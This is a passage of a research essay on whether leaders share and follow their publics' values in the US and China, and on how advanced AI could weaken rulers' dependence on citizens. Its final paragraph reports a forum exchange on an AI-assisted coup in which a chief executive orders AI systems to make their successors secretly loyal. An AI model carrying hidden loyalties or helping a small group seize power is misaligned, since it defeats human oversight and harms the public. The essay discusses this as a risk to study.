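Kertzer also compared what elites and citizens wanted, using surveys that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation, has run since the 1970s. Across twelve waves between 1975 and 2018, 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public answered matching questions. The correlation between leaders' and the public's answers across questions ranged from 0.38 in the 2016 wave to 0.80 in the 1986 wave. Adjusting for demographic characteristics such as age, sex and education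 raised the range to 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the kinds of people who become leaders, since an older male graduate outside politics would have given similar answers.

Adjusting for education helps explain why leaders differ from the public, but a forecast needs the unadjusted figures because it depends on the values leaders actually hold. In 2016, the correlation between the public's and leaders' answers across questions was 0.38, so the public's answers accounted for only about 14% of the variation in leaders' answers.

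The correlation can also be high when the gap between leaders and the public is large. If leaders were 30 points more favourable than the public to every policy on the list, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Page and Jacobs, in *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, looked at the gaps themselves and found many substantial disagreements between American decision-makers and the public over about 30 years, which did not tend to narrow. This is compatible with a high correlation, because leaders and citizens may largely agree about which policies are better than others and still disagree about whether to adopt a particular one.

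Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between the answers of elites and the public in the control groups of Kertzer's experiments, which covered domestic as well as foreign policy. Because they did not adjust for demographics, this result gives more support for predicting leaders' views from public opinion. But in one study, military officers and students made very different decisions about the same foreign crisis. In another, ordinary people expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while elites thought that supporting it might even help.

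### Leaders who misread the public

A leader who doesn't share the public's values might still try to follow them, but this requires knowing what they are. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) tests whether American foreign policy leaders know what the public thinks, using seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024. It compares 4,852 leaders' guesses about what share of Americans held a particular view with the answers of 13,687 members of the public. The 24 questions covered subjects such as trade, immigration, NATO and weapons for Ukraine.

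The leaders' guesses were close to the truth on only one of the 24 questions, about using force to protect the oil supply. Across all 24, the correlation between their guesses and actual public support was 0.06, so how popular leaders thought a policy was had almost no relation to how popular it really was. In earlier studies of domestic issues, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97.

The errors nearly all went in the same direction. On average, 80% of leaders underestimated support for policies that involved the United States more in the world, and 93% overestimated support for withdrawing from it. RealClearWorld's *How the Elite Misjudge the U.S. Electorate on International Engagement* (2016) reports, for example, that 64% of the public that year wanted the country to play an active part in world affairs, while leaders guessed 49% on average. Kertzer and colleagues found no peak at 50%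 in the individual guesses, which suggests that leaders weren't just picking the middle because they had no idea.

People often assume that others agree with them. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes this as a general habit in domestic politics, but it can't explain the errors about foreign policy, because leaders who favoured international engagement also underestimated how many citizens agreed with them. Kertzer and colleagues think that leaders rely on a stereotype of the public as isolationist. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues' 2025 draft of *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* expresses the idea as a formula:

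estimate = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype.

D is how similar to the public a leader feels, from 0 to 1. If two leaders both have a D of 0.2 and imagine that a typical public gives an internationalist policy 40% support, the one who favours the policy (own view 100%) will guess 52%, and the one who opposes it (own view 0%) will guess 32%. If the true figure is 64%, both guesses are too low, but the supporter's is closer. The survey data show the same pattern.

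A 2018 experiment tested how the stereotype of an isolationist public affects a decision about sending troops. Respondents read about an African country that had invaded a weaker neighbour and was killing civilians. Half learned that NATO supported military action to push the invaders out, and half that NATO opposed it. NATO's backing raised public support for sending American forces by 19 points. It raised leaders' own support by about as much, but they guessed that the public's would rise by only 4 points. They underestimated public support for the mission by 43 points when NATO backed it and by 28 when NATO opposed it. Leaders who saw the public as most isolationist were the furthest off.

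Anyone can misjudge other people's opinions, so the researchers asked the public to guess too. Ordinary Americans also underestimated public support, but by about 15 points less than the leaders did. The leaders' error can't be explained by their having in mind the citizens who follow politics most closely, because NATO's support had an even larger effect on those citizens.

Such errors may have changed what the United States did. Kertzer and colleagues cite historical research on the American withdrawal from Somalia, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993 after American soldiers died in Mogadishu. Officials expected the public to turn against the mission, but polls showed that Americans were much more willing to continue than the White House assumed. A government that tries to follow public opinion may therefore follow a mistaken idea of it, and accurate surveys of citizens would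 then predict its behaviour badly.

However, the "leaders" in these surveys are a mixed group. Of the 588 in the 2018 sample, 181 worked at think tanks and 212 were academics, according to Duck of Minerva's *Why Do Opinion Leaders Misjudge Public Attitudes* (2019), which adds that officials and congressional staff have become harder to recruit. Many of the think-tank staff and academics had served in government, and American officials often come from these circles. Officials and congressional aides made similar errors to the others. But most of the more than 6,000 people invited by email didn't take part, and nobody can check whether the sample represents a group as loosely defined as the foreign policy establishment.

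State politicians also misread the public. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 politicians in 2012 and 2014 and found that those in both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. One possible reason is that Republican citizens had become especially likely to contact their legislators. Better information might correct errors like this, but it would not necessarily change policy. Adam Thal, in research discussed by the Niskanen Center, found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, and that correcting them barely changed their opinions.

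Dictators may find it even harder to learn what their publics want. The 2025 draft by Kertzer and colleagues mentions the "dictator's dilemma", in which the more power rulers have over people, the less they can learn about what people want, because nobody dares to tell them. Preference falsification must make public opinion hard for the Chinese leadership to judge, as it does for foreign researchers, though the party has sources that researchers lack, such as internal reports and the monitoring of private messages.

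### Entrenching one's own party

A lead in AI would test whether leaders would want to make their power permanent if they could. Experiments on American politicians address this question more directly than surveys about foreign policy do. In *Elitism versus Populism* (2025), the political scientist Curtis Bram examines whether politicians are more committed to fair political competition than the people who elect them.

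On abstract questions, politicians and the public seem to hold similar values. Large majorities of both said that a majority must respect the rights of the minority, though politicians were more likely to say so. But neither group had to give anything up to say this, and politicians know better than most people which answers sound respectable.

Three of Bram's five experiments therefore used concrete proposals. State legislators considered a plan to replace the bipartisan committee that drew voting districts with one appointed entirely by the governor. Another plan would have made it harder for the minority party to object to new judges. Local officials considered changing the voting system in a way that would help the party in control, or letting the top official add members to the governing board. Some respondents learned that their own party was in control and would benefit, while others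 read the same proposal without learning which party was in control. Someone who judged the proposals purely on principle would give the same answer in either case.

| | Rise in support when own party benefits | Guessed support among own party's politicians | Guessed support among the other party's politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials | 17 points | 60% | 70% |
| State legislators | 12 points | just over 50% | 70% |
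| General public | 11 points | 62% | 64% |

Politicians were at least as partisan as the public by this measure, but the average legislator slightly opposed the proposals even when their own party would benefit. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), legislators averaged 0.34 when they didn't know who would benefit and 0.46 when their own party would. The public averaged 0.44 and 0.56, but those figures cover local proposals as well as state ones, so the levels are not strictly comparable.

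The guesses in the last two columns suggest one motive. Politicians who expected their opponents to support such proposals were more willing to do so too. Bram compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side breaks the rules because it thinks the other will. Rival states could reason the same way, even if neither initially wanted to dominate. But Bram measured these expectations after respondents had read the proposals, so the expectations may partly be excuses.

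The other two experiments offered a more extreme choice. In early 2024, local officials and members of the public chose between pairs of imagined futures that differed in who won that year's elections, how the respondent's pay changed and what their own party did to the election rules. The most drastic rule banned all the other party's candidates from every office in the state. That ban made members of the public only 8 percentage points less likely to choose a future, while their party winning the presidency and Congress made them 34 points more likely to choose it. The same victory made officials 57 points more likely to choose a future. Officials saw a future that combined this victory with the total ban 119 times, and chose it 65% of the time.

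The 65% of officials do not necessarily favour one-party rule, because the other future on offer usually involved a milder undemocratic rule and often an election defeat as well. Some may also have assumed that a court would strike down a total ban within days. Only about 4% to 5% of the politicians contacted for the first two surveys responded, so the samples may be unusual. Still, the experiments do not support the hope that American politicians would restrain themselves out of principle if their party gained a decisive advantage. Bram concludes that because neither politicians nor citizens reliably defend democracy, it depends on institutions that limit the majority's power.

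### Evidence on Chinese elites

Nobody has run comparable paired experiments in China. The largest group for which there is good evidence is the Communist Party's membership of about 100 million, or roughly one person in fourteen. In *Enlightened One-Party Rule?* (2020), Chengyuan Ji and Junyan Jiang compared members with the general public in several nationally representative surveys. Members held more liberal views on average about gender equality, political pluralism and openness to the outside world. This was mainly because the party recruits educated people, who tend to hold such views whether or not they join. Kertzer similarly found that demographics explain much of the gap between American leaders and the public.

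Fear probably doesn't explain all of these results. Party members have more to lose than other people from an unorthodox answer, so fear should make them seem less favourable to pluralism than they are. It could explain some of the result on gender equality, which the party officially supports.

In *China's Ideological Spectrum* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu used a large online survey and found that people who preferred authoritarian rule also tended to favour nationalism, state control of the economy and traditional social values. Those who preferred democratic institutions tended to favour markets and were less nationalistic. This second set of views was more common among richer and better-educated people and in more developed provinces. The views in each set were only loosely linked, and people who choose to take a political survey online are not typical of the country. But if the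 pattern is real, the class China draws its officials from is more liberal than the public as a whole.

In the list experiments of 2020, however, graduates supported the regime more than people with little schooling did. Both results can be true if many educated people resemble the critics in Jee and Zhang's research, who opposed the system but feared losing the status it gave them. In that case, their liberal values would have little influence on what they did as officials.

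Studies of officials themselves are rare and usually concern their work. Tianguang Meng, Jennifer Pan and Ping Yang surveyed 1,377 provincial and city leaders for *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation* (2017) to find out whether the leaders took citizens' suggestions into account. The study did not measure how they would weigh freedom against security or compatriots against foreigners.

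A survey of students at China's two most prestigious universities gives more direct evidence about people who might later lead the country. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University about AI. Xi Jinping and his predecessor, Hu Jintao, both studied at Tsinghua.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
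| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17% | 64% |

The students, a future elite, held views close to those of other Chinese respondents on the two questions where a comparison is possible, although the wording and samples differed. In a 2022 international Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. In another Chinese survey, about 33% supported some kind of pause in AI development.

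More students ranked surveillance first than any other danger (27%), while the welfare of AI systems came last. The answer about surveillance is mildly critical of something the Chinese government does a great deal of, which suggests that at least some students answered candidly, even though they took the survey on a platform reserved for their university and gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment.

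The survey has serious limits as a guide to how China would use a lead in AI. Most of the questions are about what students expect to happen, and people with the same values can disagree about whether AI is dangerous. The students also answered before most of the recent progress in AI, which may have changed many minds. Only a tiny fraction of them will ever come near the top of China's leadership, whose members are mostly in their sixties or older. A student who was 20 in 2024 will not be 60 until 2064. If one country gains a lasting lead much sooner than that, people with quite different upbringings will decide how to use it.

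### Who reaches the top

Those few will not be a random sample of their classmates, because high office takes decades of effort and usually the defeat of many rivals, which puts off people who don't much want power. Two graduates of the same age, sex and university can therefore differ greatly if one became a provincial party secretary and the other a dentist. The demographic adjustments in Kertzer's analysis can't remove this difference, because surveys of the public rarely measure how much people want power.

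Bram cites research suggesting that moderates in the United States have become less willing to run for office, partly because the job now involves constant conflict with ideologues. About a quarter of the local officials in the first experiment called themselves very liberal or very conservative, and these officials responded more strongly than the others to learning that their own party would gain. If people with firm views are more likely to enter politics and to put up with it long enough to rise, this tendency should be stronger in Washington than in local government.

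Selection can have large effects because it repeats at every promotion. Suppose a small share of junior politicians are ruthless, meaning they would do almost anything to gain and keep power. If ruthless people are twice as likely as others to win each promotion, the ratio of ruthless to other politicians doubles each time. The table shows the share who are ruthless after six promotions, using invented starting shares.

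| Advantage at each promotion | 1% ruthless at the start | 2% ruthless at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as likely to rise | 10% | 19% |
| Twice as likely to rise | 39% | 57% |

A country with twice as many ruthless people as another could have half as many ruthless leaders (19% against 39%) if its system of promotion favoured them less. How a country chooses its leaders may therefore matter more than a difference between publics large enough for a good survey to detect easily. The same arithmetic applies to good qualities, such as competence or patience, if they help people to rise.

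It isn't clear which country's system is worse in this respect. Chinese officials usually rise through many posts, promoted by superiors who know them far better than voters know candidates. Those superiors may weed out the reckless, but they may also reward loyalty and skill at infighting. American voters can reject someone they dislike, although they see mostly what campaigns want them to see. A candidate can also win the presidency without having held public office, as Donald Trump did in 2016. Such a candidate hasn't been repeatedly selected for ruthlessness in lower offices, but others have also had fewer chances to notice whether he is ruthless.

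Even if selection had no effect, a single ruler's values would be hard to predict from the public's average. In the 60-country survey on sharing money, Americans score about one standard deviation more universalist than Chinese respondents, which is a large gap for such surveys. If each country picked its ruler at random, the American ruler would be less universalist than the Chinese ruler about 24% of the time. The size of people's moral circles typically differs by about 3 points between two countries and about 13 between individuals, so a randomly picked ruler from the country with the narrower average would have the wider circle about 44% of the time.

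No survey has sampled the Politburo or an American president's inner circle, and the answers would be hard to interpret because respondents would know they could leak. Other evidence comes from speeches, biographies and the accounts of people who have worked with these leaders. But speeches are meant to persuade, and former colleagues usually have grudges or careers to protect. Past decisions are harder to fake, but leaders made them under pressure from rivals, allies and the public, and a leader with a decisive advantage in AI might face much less of that pressure.

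## Whether governments do what their publics want

Leaders who don't share their public's values may still act on them if ignoring the public would harm them too much. Responsiveness is how closely government action follows what the public wants. American researchers usually study it by comparing polls with laws. In China, where people may not answer political polls honestly, researchers have written to officials to see who gets a reply.

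### Polls and laws in the United States

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) compared answers to 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 with federal policy. Each question asked whether people favoured a specific policy change, and Gilens and Page checked whether the change happened within four years. They estimated support at the 50th income percentile to represent average citizens, and at the 90th to represent economic elites. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so these "elites" were comfortable but not very rich.

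The researchers also looked up where powerful interest groups and industries stood on each change. If F groups were in favour and O were opposed, the score was

ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1),

with a group counting as half if it had only a mild preference. The logarithm makes each extra group matter less. A second supporter adds 0.41 to the score, while an eleventh adds only 0.09.

Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups sometimes want the same thing, so Gilens and Page used multiple regression to estimate each group's influence separately. Roughly, this method compares policies that the affluent and interest groups liked equally but average citizens liked to different degrees. If the policies that average citizens preferred were no more likely to be adopted, their estimated influence is zero. In the table, a larger number means a stronger link with policy.

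| | Considered alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With average citizens and interest groups held neutral, a policy change had an 18% chance of happening if one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45% chance if four in five did. With affluent people and interest groups held neutral, the chance stayed near 30% whether few or many average citizens were in favour. Interest groups made about as much difference as affluent people, and the groups' positions were almost unrelated to what average citizens wanted (a correlation of 0.04).

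The American system also makes it easier to block a change than to pass one. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43% of the time. The three sets of preferences together accounted for about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so anyone using them to predict a particular decision would often be wrong.

### Getting one's way by coincidence

Average citizens often get the policies they want, because they usually agree with the affluent. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies (89.6%). On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and average citizens 87 times (47%).

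That near-even split doesn't show that the two groups had equal influence, because the middle opposed 107 of the 185 changes and most proposed changes fail. If the government had ignored both groups, and the changes each favoured had passed at the overall rate, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened. Pass rates are a better comparison. Changes that only the affluent favoured passed 37% of the time, against 26% for changes that only the middle favoured. With so few cases, chance could explain a fair part of that difference.

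*The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (Gilens 2015) answers this kind of criticism by distinguishing influence from agreement. If a king consults only his brother, who happens to agree with the public on 90% of decisions, royal policy will match public opinion 90% of the time, but it would not change if the public changed its mind. A public can also have influence and still lose most of the time, as it would if it pushed its government from granting none of its demands to granting a third of them.

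Leaders can also produce agreement by persuading the public to want what they have already decided to do. Gilens and Page accept that this may be one reason average and affluent Americans think alike.

The political scientist Peter Enns agrees with the distinction but thinks middle-income people have little to complain about. Gilens had calculated that affluent people were twice as likely as those in the middle to get policies they strongly favoured. *Reconsidering the Middle* (Enns, 2015) argues that this difference comes from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. But a few outcomes can matter a great deal, and Gilens and Page list trade, taxes, corporate regulation and abortion among the issues that divide the two groups.

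When leaders and the public happen to want the same things, public opinion predicts policy as well as it would if it influenced leaders. A coincidental match stops being useful for forecasting when the two come to want different things, which is when a forecaster would most want to know who prevails.

### A newer challenge

Critics have also questioned whether the method can measure influence. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulated data to argue that it badly underestimates the influence of average citizens. But the simulation is weak evidence because it discarded about 95% of the datasets it generated, and average citizens' influence tended to look small in the ones it kept.

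*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) raises a more serious challenge, which concerns an earlier analysis by Gilens. Gilens kept only the policies on which support among rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points, and support among the poor then seemed to make no difference to what passed. Enns argues that this is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears when they are combined. The following table illustrates the paradox with invented numbers.

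| | 30% of the poor in favour | 60% of the poor in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Policies the rich like more | 32 of 80 pass (40%) | 10 of 20 pass (50%) |
| Policies the poor like more | 4 of 20 pass (20%) | 24 of 80 pass (30%) |
| All policies | 36 of 100 pass (36%) | 34 of 100 pass (34%) |

In each of the first two rows, greater support among the poor raises the pass rate by 10 points. In the last row, it seems to lower the rate slightly because most policies that appeal to the poor are ones the rich like less, and those pass less often.

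When Enns took account of which group liked each policy more, the estimated effect of support at the 10th income percentile rose from 0.02 to 0.33, while the effect at the 90th percentile fell from 0.46 to 0.31. This doesn't show that the poor have influence, because the two groups' opinions are so similar that the corrected method also produced a positive effect for the poor when Enns simulated a government that obeyed only the affluent. The regression with all three sets of preferences has a related problem, because its results depend on an estimate of how strongly the errors in measuring the groups' opinions are correlated, and Enns thinks that estimate is too high.

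The rich still seem to have an advantage in the invented table, since policies they like more pass 20 percentage points more often. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this point about the real data in a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026). Enns replied that it may not be an advantage, because the pattern holds even for policies that most affluent people oppose. In 1986, for example, only 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted to cut spending on Medicare, the health programme for older people, by $700 million, so most affluent people would not have wanted that cut to have a better chance of passing. Gelman and Enns agree that the data don't cover the truly rich, who may have far more influence than a family at the 90th percentile.

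Enns also found that the views of the public as a whole and those of interest groups were about equally strongly related to policy. This casts doubt on the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence. But the public as a whole includes the affluent, so the result can't show how much of the relationship is due to everyone else.

### Writing to Chinese county governments

*Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) is based on a request for help posted on the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments. The invented writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and had a sick mother and a son at school to support. He said his local residential committee had turned him down for the *dibao*, a minimum-income payment, and he asked the county for help.

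A random quarter of the counties received only this request. In the others, the man added that people around him had the same problem and would see what they could do about it together, or that he would have to report the matter to higher officials, or that he was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

| Message | Any reply | Reply the public could see | Reply with direct information |
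|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| Party loyalty | 36% | 25% | 18% |

Both threats clearly raised the reply rate. The difference between them could be due to chance, as could the 4-point effect of party loyalty. The hint of collective action was so mild that most people who commented on the design beforehand expected it to have no effect, but it was the only addition that clearly made officials more likely to answer in public. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public answer is the easiest way to reach several people who share a grievance, while an official worried about superiors would prefer to settle the matter quietly.

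County officials don't face competitive elections, but they depend on higher officials for promotion. Those higher officials can't watch every county, so citizens' complaints help them find out which subordinates are causing trouble. Protests also disrupt local government and may scare off investors, so even officials with no hope of promotion have a reason to prevent them. This responsiveness is compatible with repression, since an official may answer a letter to stop people organising and call the police if they organise anyway. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese censors are more concerned with posts about collective action than with criticism of the government.

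A 32% reply rate is low by international standards but not extraordinary. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) combined 41 experiments, 33 of them American, with an average reply rate of 53%. The lowest rate, 19%, came from American state legislators. Elected officials were about 18 points less likely to reply than unelected ones, perhaps partly because answering enquiries is a larger part of an administrator's job. The experiments used different requests, so we can't use them to rank the two countries.

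A reply also doesn't mean that policy will change. Chen and colleagues measured only what officials wrote to an invented family, not whether a real family would have received money. Officials seem to answer questions about taxes, unemployment benefits and support for businesses roughly as often as questions about the *dibao*, but none of these requests challenges the party. Officials might respond very differently to a letter asking for a free press, which a county government couldn't grant anyway.

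### The end of zero-Covid

China's zero-Covid policy was a much larger test of what the public can achieve. From early 2020, the government used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to stamp out each outbreak. Surveys that year found very high satisfaction with its handling of the epidemic. Fear probably inflated the figures, but people had good reasons to approve. Life in much of China was fairly normal for most of the next two years, while more than 800,000 Americans had died of Covid by the end of 2021.

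The Omicron variant, which spreads much faster, made the policy far more harmful. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months under lockdown in the spring of 2022, and some ran short of food. The economy grew by 3% that year, against a target of about 5.5%, and youth unemployment reached almost 20% in the summer. Xi Jinping still defended the policy at the party congress in October.

On 11 November the government shortened quarantines and relaxed some other rules. Thirteen days later, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. Protests followed in many cities. People held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of the remaining restrictions.

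The protests may have helped end the policy, which would fit the county experiment, in which even a hint of collective action got results. But the policy might have collapsed within weeks without them. The first relaxation came before the fire. By late November, infections had reached record levels of around 40,000 reported cases a day, and local governments were losing the ability to trace them.

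Economic strain can't explain the timing by itself either, because the damage was already severe in the spring. It may have persuaded leaders that the policy had to end at some point, and the spread of infection and the protests may then have determined when. According to European officials, Xi told the visiting president of the European Council on 1 December that the protesters were mostly students frustrated after three years of the epidemic, and that Omicron was less deadly. The remark suggests that he was aware of both pressures, but it doesn't show which of them influenced his decision.

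It is also unclear whether the public got what it wanted. Many people were tired of lockdowns but still afraid of the virus, and a gradual reopening after a vaccination drive would probably have suited them better. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Outside estimates put deaths in the two months after reopening at a million or more. Meanwhile, police tracked down and detained some of the protesters.

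In 2018 the Chinese public strongly preferred security to freedom, but this did little to predict how long people would tolerate zero-Covid, because by late 2022 the lockdowns themselves were threatening jobs, food supply and safety.

### Public opinion and AI policy

Most Americans are wary of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 51% were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 11% were more excited than concerned. More people worried that the government would regulate AI too little (58%) than too much (21%). In a Gallup survey the following spring, 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development.

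Federal AI policy has mostly gone against public opinion. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The public had more success in the Senate and in some states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for years, and California and New York have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This roughly fits Gilens and Page's results, which suggest that an industry with money and lobbyists can often prevent a new federal law, even a popular one.

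Voters had a more direct say on 3 November 2026, when communities in ten states voted on measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Political Wire, citing CNBC's count of 41 measures, reported that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. According to the news site Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are strong evidence that some American publics can affect AI policy, because the voters made the decision themselves. They are weaker evidence about what Americans think of AI. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and might have fought a large factory for the same reasons. The measures also reached the ballot in places where opposition was already organised. A company that loses such a vote can often build in another county, so local restrictions may move AI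 development elsewhere without slowing it much.

Chinese policy looks closer to Chinese opinion. The Ipsos survey found that most people in China expect AI to do more good than harm, and the government has promoted it in industry, schools and public services. The students surveyed at Peking and Tsinghua universities overwhelmingly wanted the government to regulate AI. Its 2023 rules already made providers of public chatbots responsible for what their systems produce, and it has since required labels on AI-generated content.

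Going by these polls alone, the Chinese government's AI policy matches public opinion more closely than the elected US government's does, but the Chinese public may not have influenced that policy. Chinese state media present AI as a source of national strength, so people may like it partly because the government promotes it. The 2023 rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which protects the party whether or not the public asked for it. AI development has not paused, though a sizeable minority of Chinese respondents supported a pause.

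Food delivery offers better evidence of public pressure. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms set such tight deadlines that riders broke traffic laws and got hurt. The article caused an outcry online. In March 2022 new rules on algorithms took effect, which required companies that manage workers with algorithms to protect those workers' pay and rest. Officials already wanted more control over technology companies, so the outcry may have affected the details of the rules more than the decision to write them.

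### War, foreign policy and outsiders

Most of the evidence that publics have some influence concerns domestic matters, such as benefits, lockdowns, electricity bills and working conditions. People notice when these go wrong and know whom to blame. Foreign policy, by contrast, is often secret, and its results may take years to appear. Leaders also misjudge public opinion on it, as the surveys of American foreign policy leaders found. Gilens and Page cite earlier research suggesting that the American public may have little or no influence on foreign policy once the views of business leaders and other elites are taken into account.

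The Iraq War shows how slowly elections can change policy. Voters probably helped to end the war, but it took five years. In November 2006, voters angry about the war gave Democrats control of Congress. Two months later, President George W. Bush announced that he was sending more than 20,000 additional troops, although polls showed that most Americans opposed this. In 2008 voters elected Barack Obama, who had promised to end the war, and the last American combat forces left in 2011.

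County officials in China responded to the threat of a complaint to their superiors, but the country's leader has no superiors. Protest might still put pressure on him, though less when the public is divided. Truex describes a survey by Liu and Li of more than 2,000 Chinese citizens, in which 55% found it acceptable to take Taiwan by force and 55% found it acceptable to leave things as they are. About half (51.5%) accepted both aggressive and peaceful options, 31.4% accepted only aggressive ones, and 17.1% only peaceful ones. The sample came from an online panel, and some people may have exaggerated their support for force. Truex thinks an invasion would come mainly from Xi's own ambitions, since Chinese public opinion doesn't force him to start one.

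People outside a country have the least influence on its government, and even within a country, officials reply to some groups less often than others. Costa found that messages from members of racial and ethnic minorities were about 9 percentage points less likely to get a reply. In one of the Chinese experiments in that analysis, by Distelhorst and Hou, city governments replied to 45% of writers with ordinary Chinese names and 30% of those with Muslim names.

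People in other countries can't vote in American elections, and Chinese officials don't have to worry that foreigners will complain to the provincial government. A state with a lasting lead in AI might make decisions that affect billions of people abroad. How it treated them would depend on its leaders, whatever power other states still had, and how many of its own citizens cared enough to object. Voters who would share money equally with a foreigner may still choose between candidates based on rents and taxes.

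## What advanced AI would change

Chinese county officials answer letters partly because they fear protests, and American politicians listen to voters because they could lose their jobs. But a protest works only if the police can't or won't stop it, and an election works only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner. In a state with advanced AI, machines could do much of the work that gives police, election officials and soldiers their influence.

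### What rulers need people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they depend on them. The paper follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced inclusive government partly to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. A state that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had to offer people schools and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure affected even dictatorships such as those in South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.

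| Rulers need people as | What people can do if unhappy | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and taxpayers | Strike, emigrate or evade taxes | Most revenue comes from AI systems and their owners |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders or join a revolt | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance replace them |
| Officials and judges | Bend rules, leak secrets or resign | AI systems draft, interpret and apply the law |

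The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can tax little, which gives people less reason to take part in politics, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on public jobs and services for citizens, though Saudis lack a vote. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has kept both its elections and its welfare state. Rentier states are therefore better evidence that rulers with their own income can withhold political rights than that they will let people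 go hungry. They also suggest that a country's institutions when the money arrives matter a great deal.

But oil replaces only the taxpayers. The Saudi government still needs soldiers, police and clerks, and AI could replace them too.

One proposed remedy is a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to help citizens. The tax could pay for benefits, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI for revenue, which is the situation it is meant to guard against. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar problem with redistribution in general, because the state gains leverage over people who live on its payments and no longer have any economic leverage over it.

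All of this could happen under a leader who doesn't want to be a tyrant. A government might automate its army because a rival is doing so, or its tax office because software is cheaper. AI officials that stay under control also don't take bribes or build their own power bases, which would appeal to honest reformers as well as dictators.

### Soldiers and engineers who can refuse

People's refusal to carry out orders is an unreliable check on power, but it sometimes decides who governs. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Two years earlier, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. Xu went to prison, other commanders obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

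*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers, and called this a greater long-run risk than imprecise weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) connects the problem to nuclear weapons, where human control has helped prevent a world war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. The paper suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces, since an enemy's officers can also refuse orders.

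A coup using AI might need very few people. In the comments on Tomás B.'s *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, a user called mako yass doubted that an AI company could secretly seize power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and USG is the US government.) The user argued that a whole team of researchers would have to be willing to do something plainly illegal and trust one another not to report it. Another user, sanyer, replied that the researchers could be AI systems, and cited a paper on such scenarios by Forethought, a research organisation. A chief executive could order these systems to make their successors secretly loyal.

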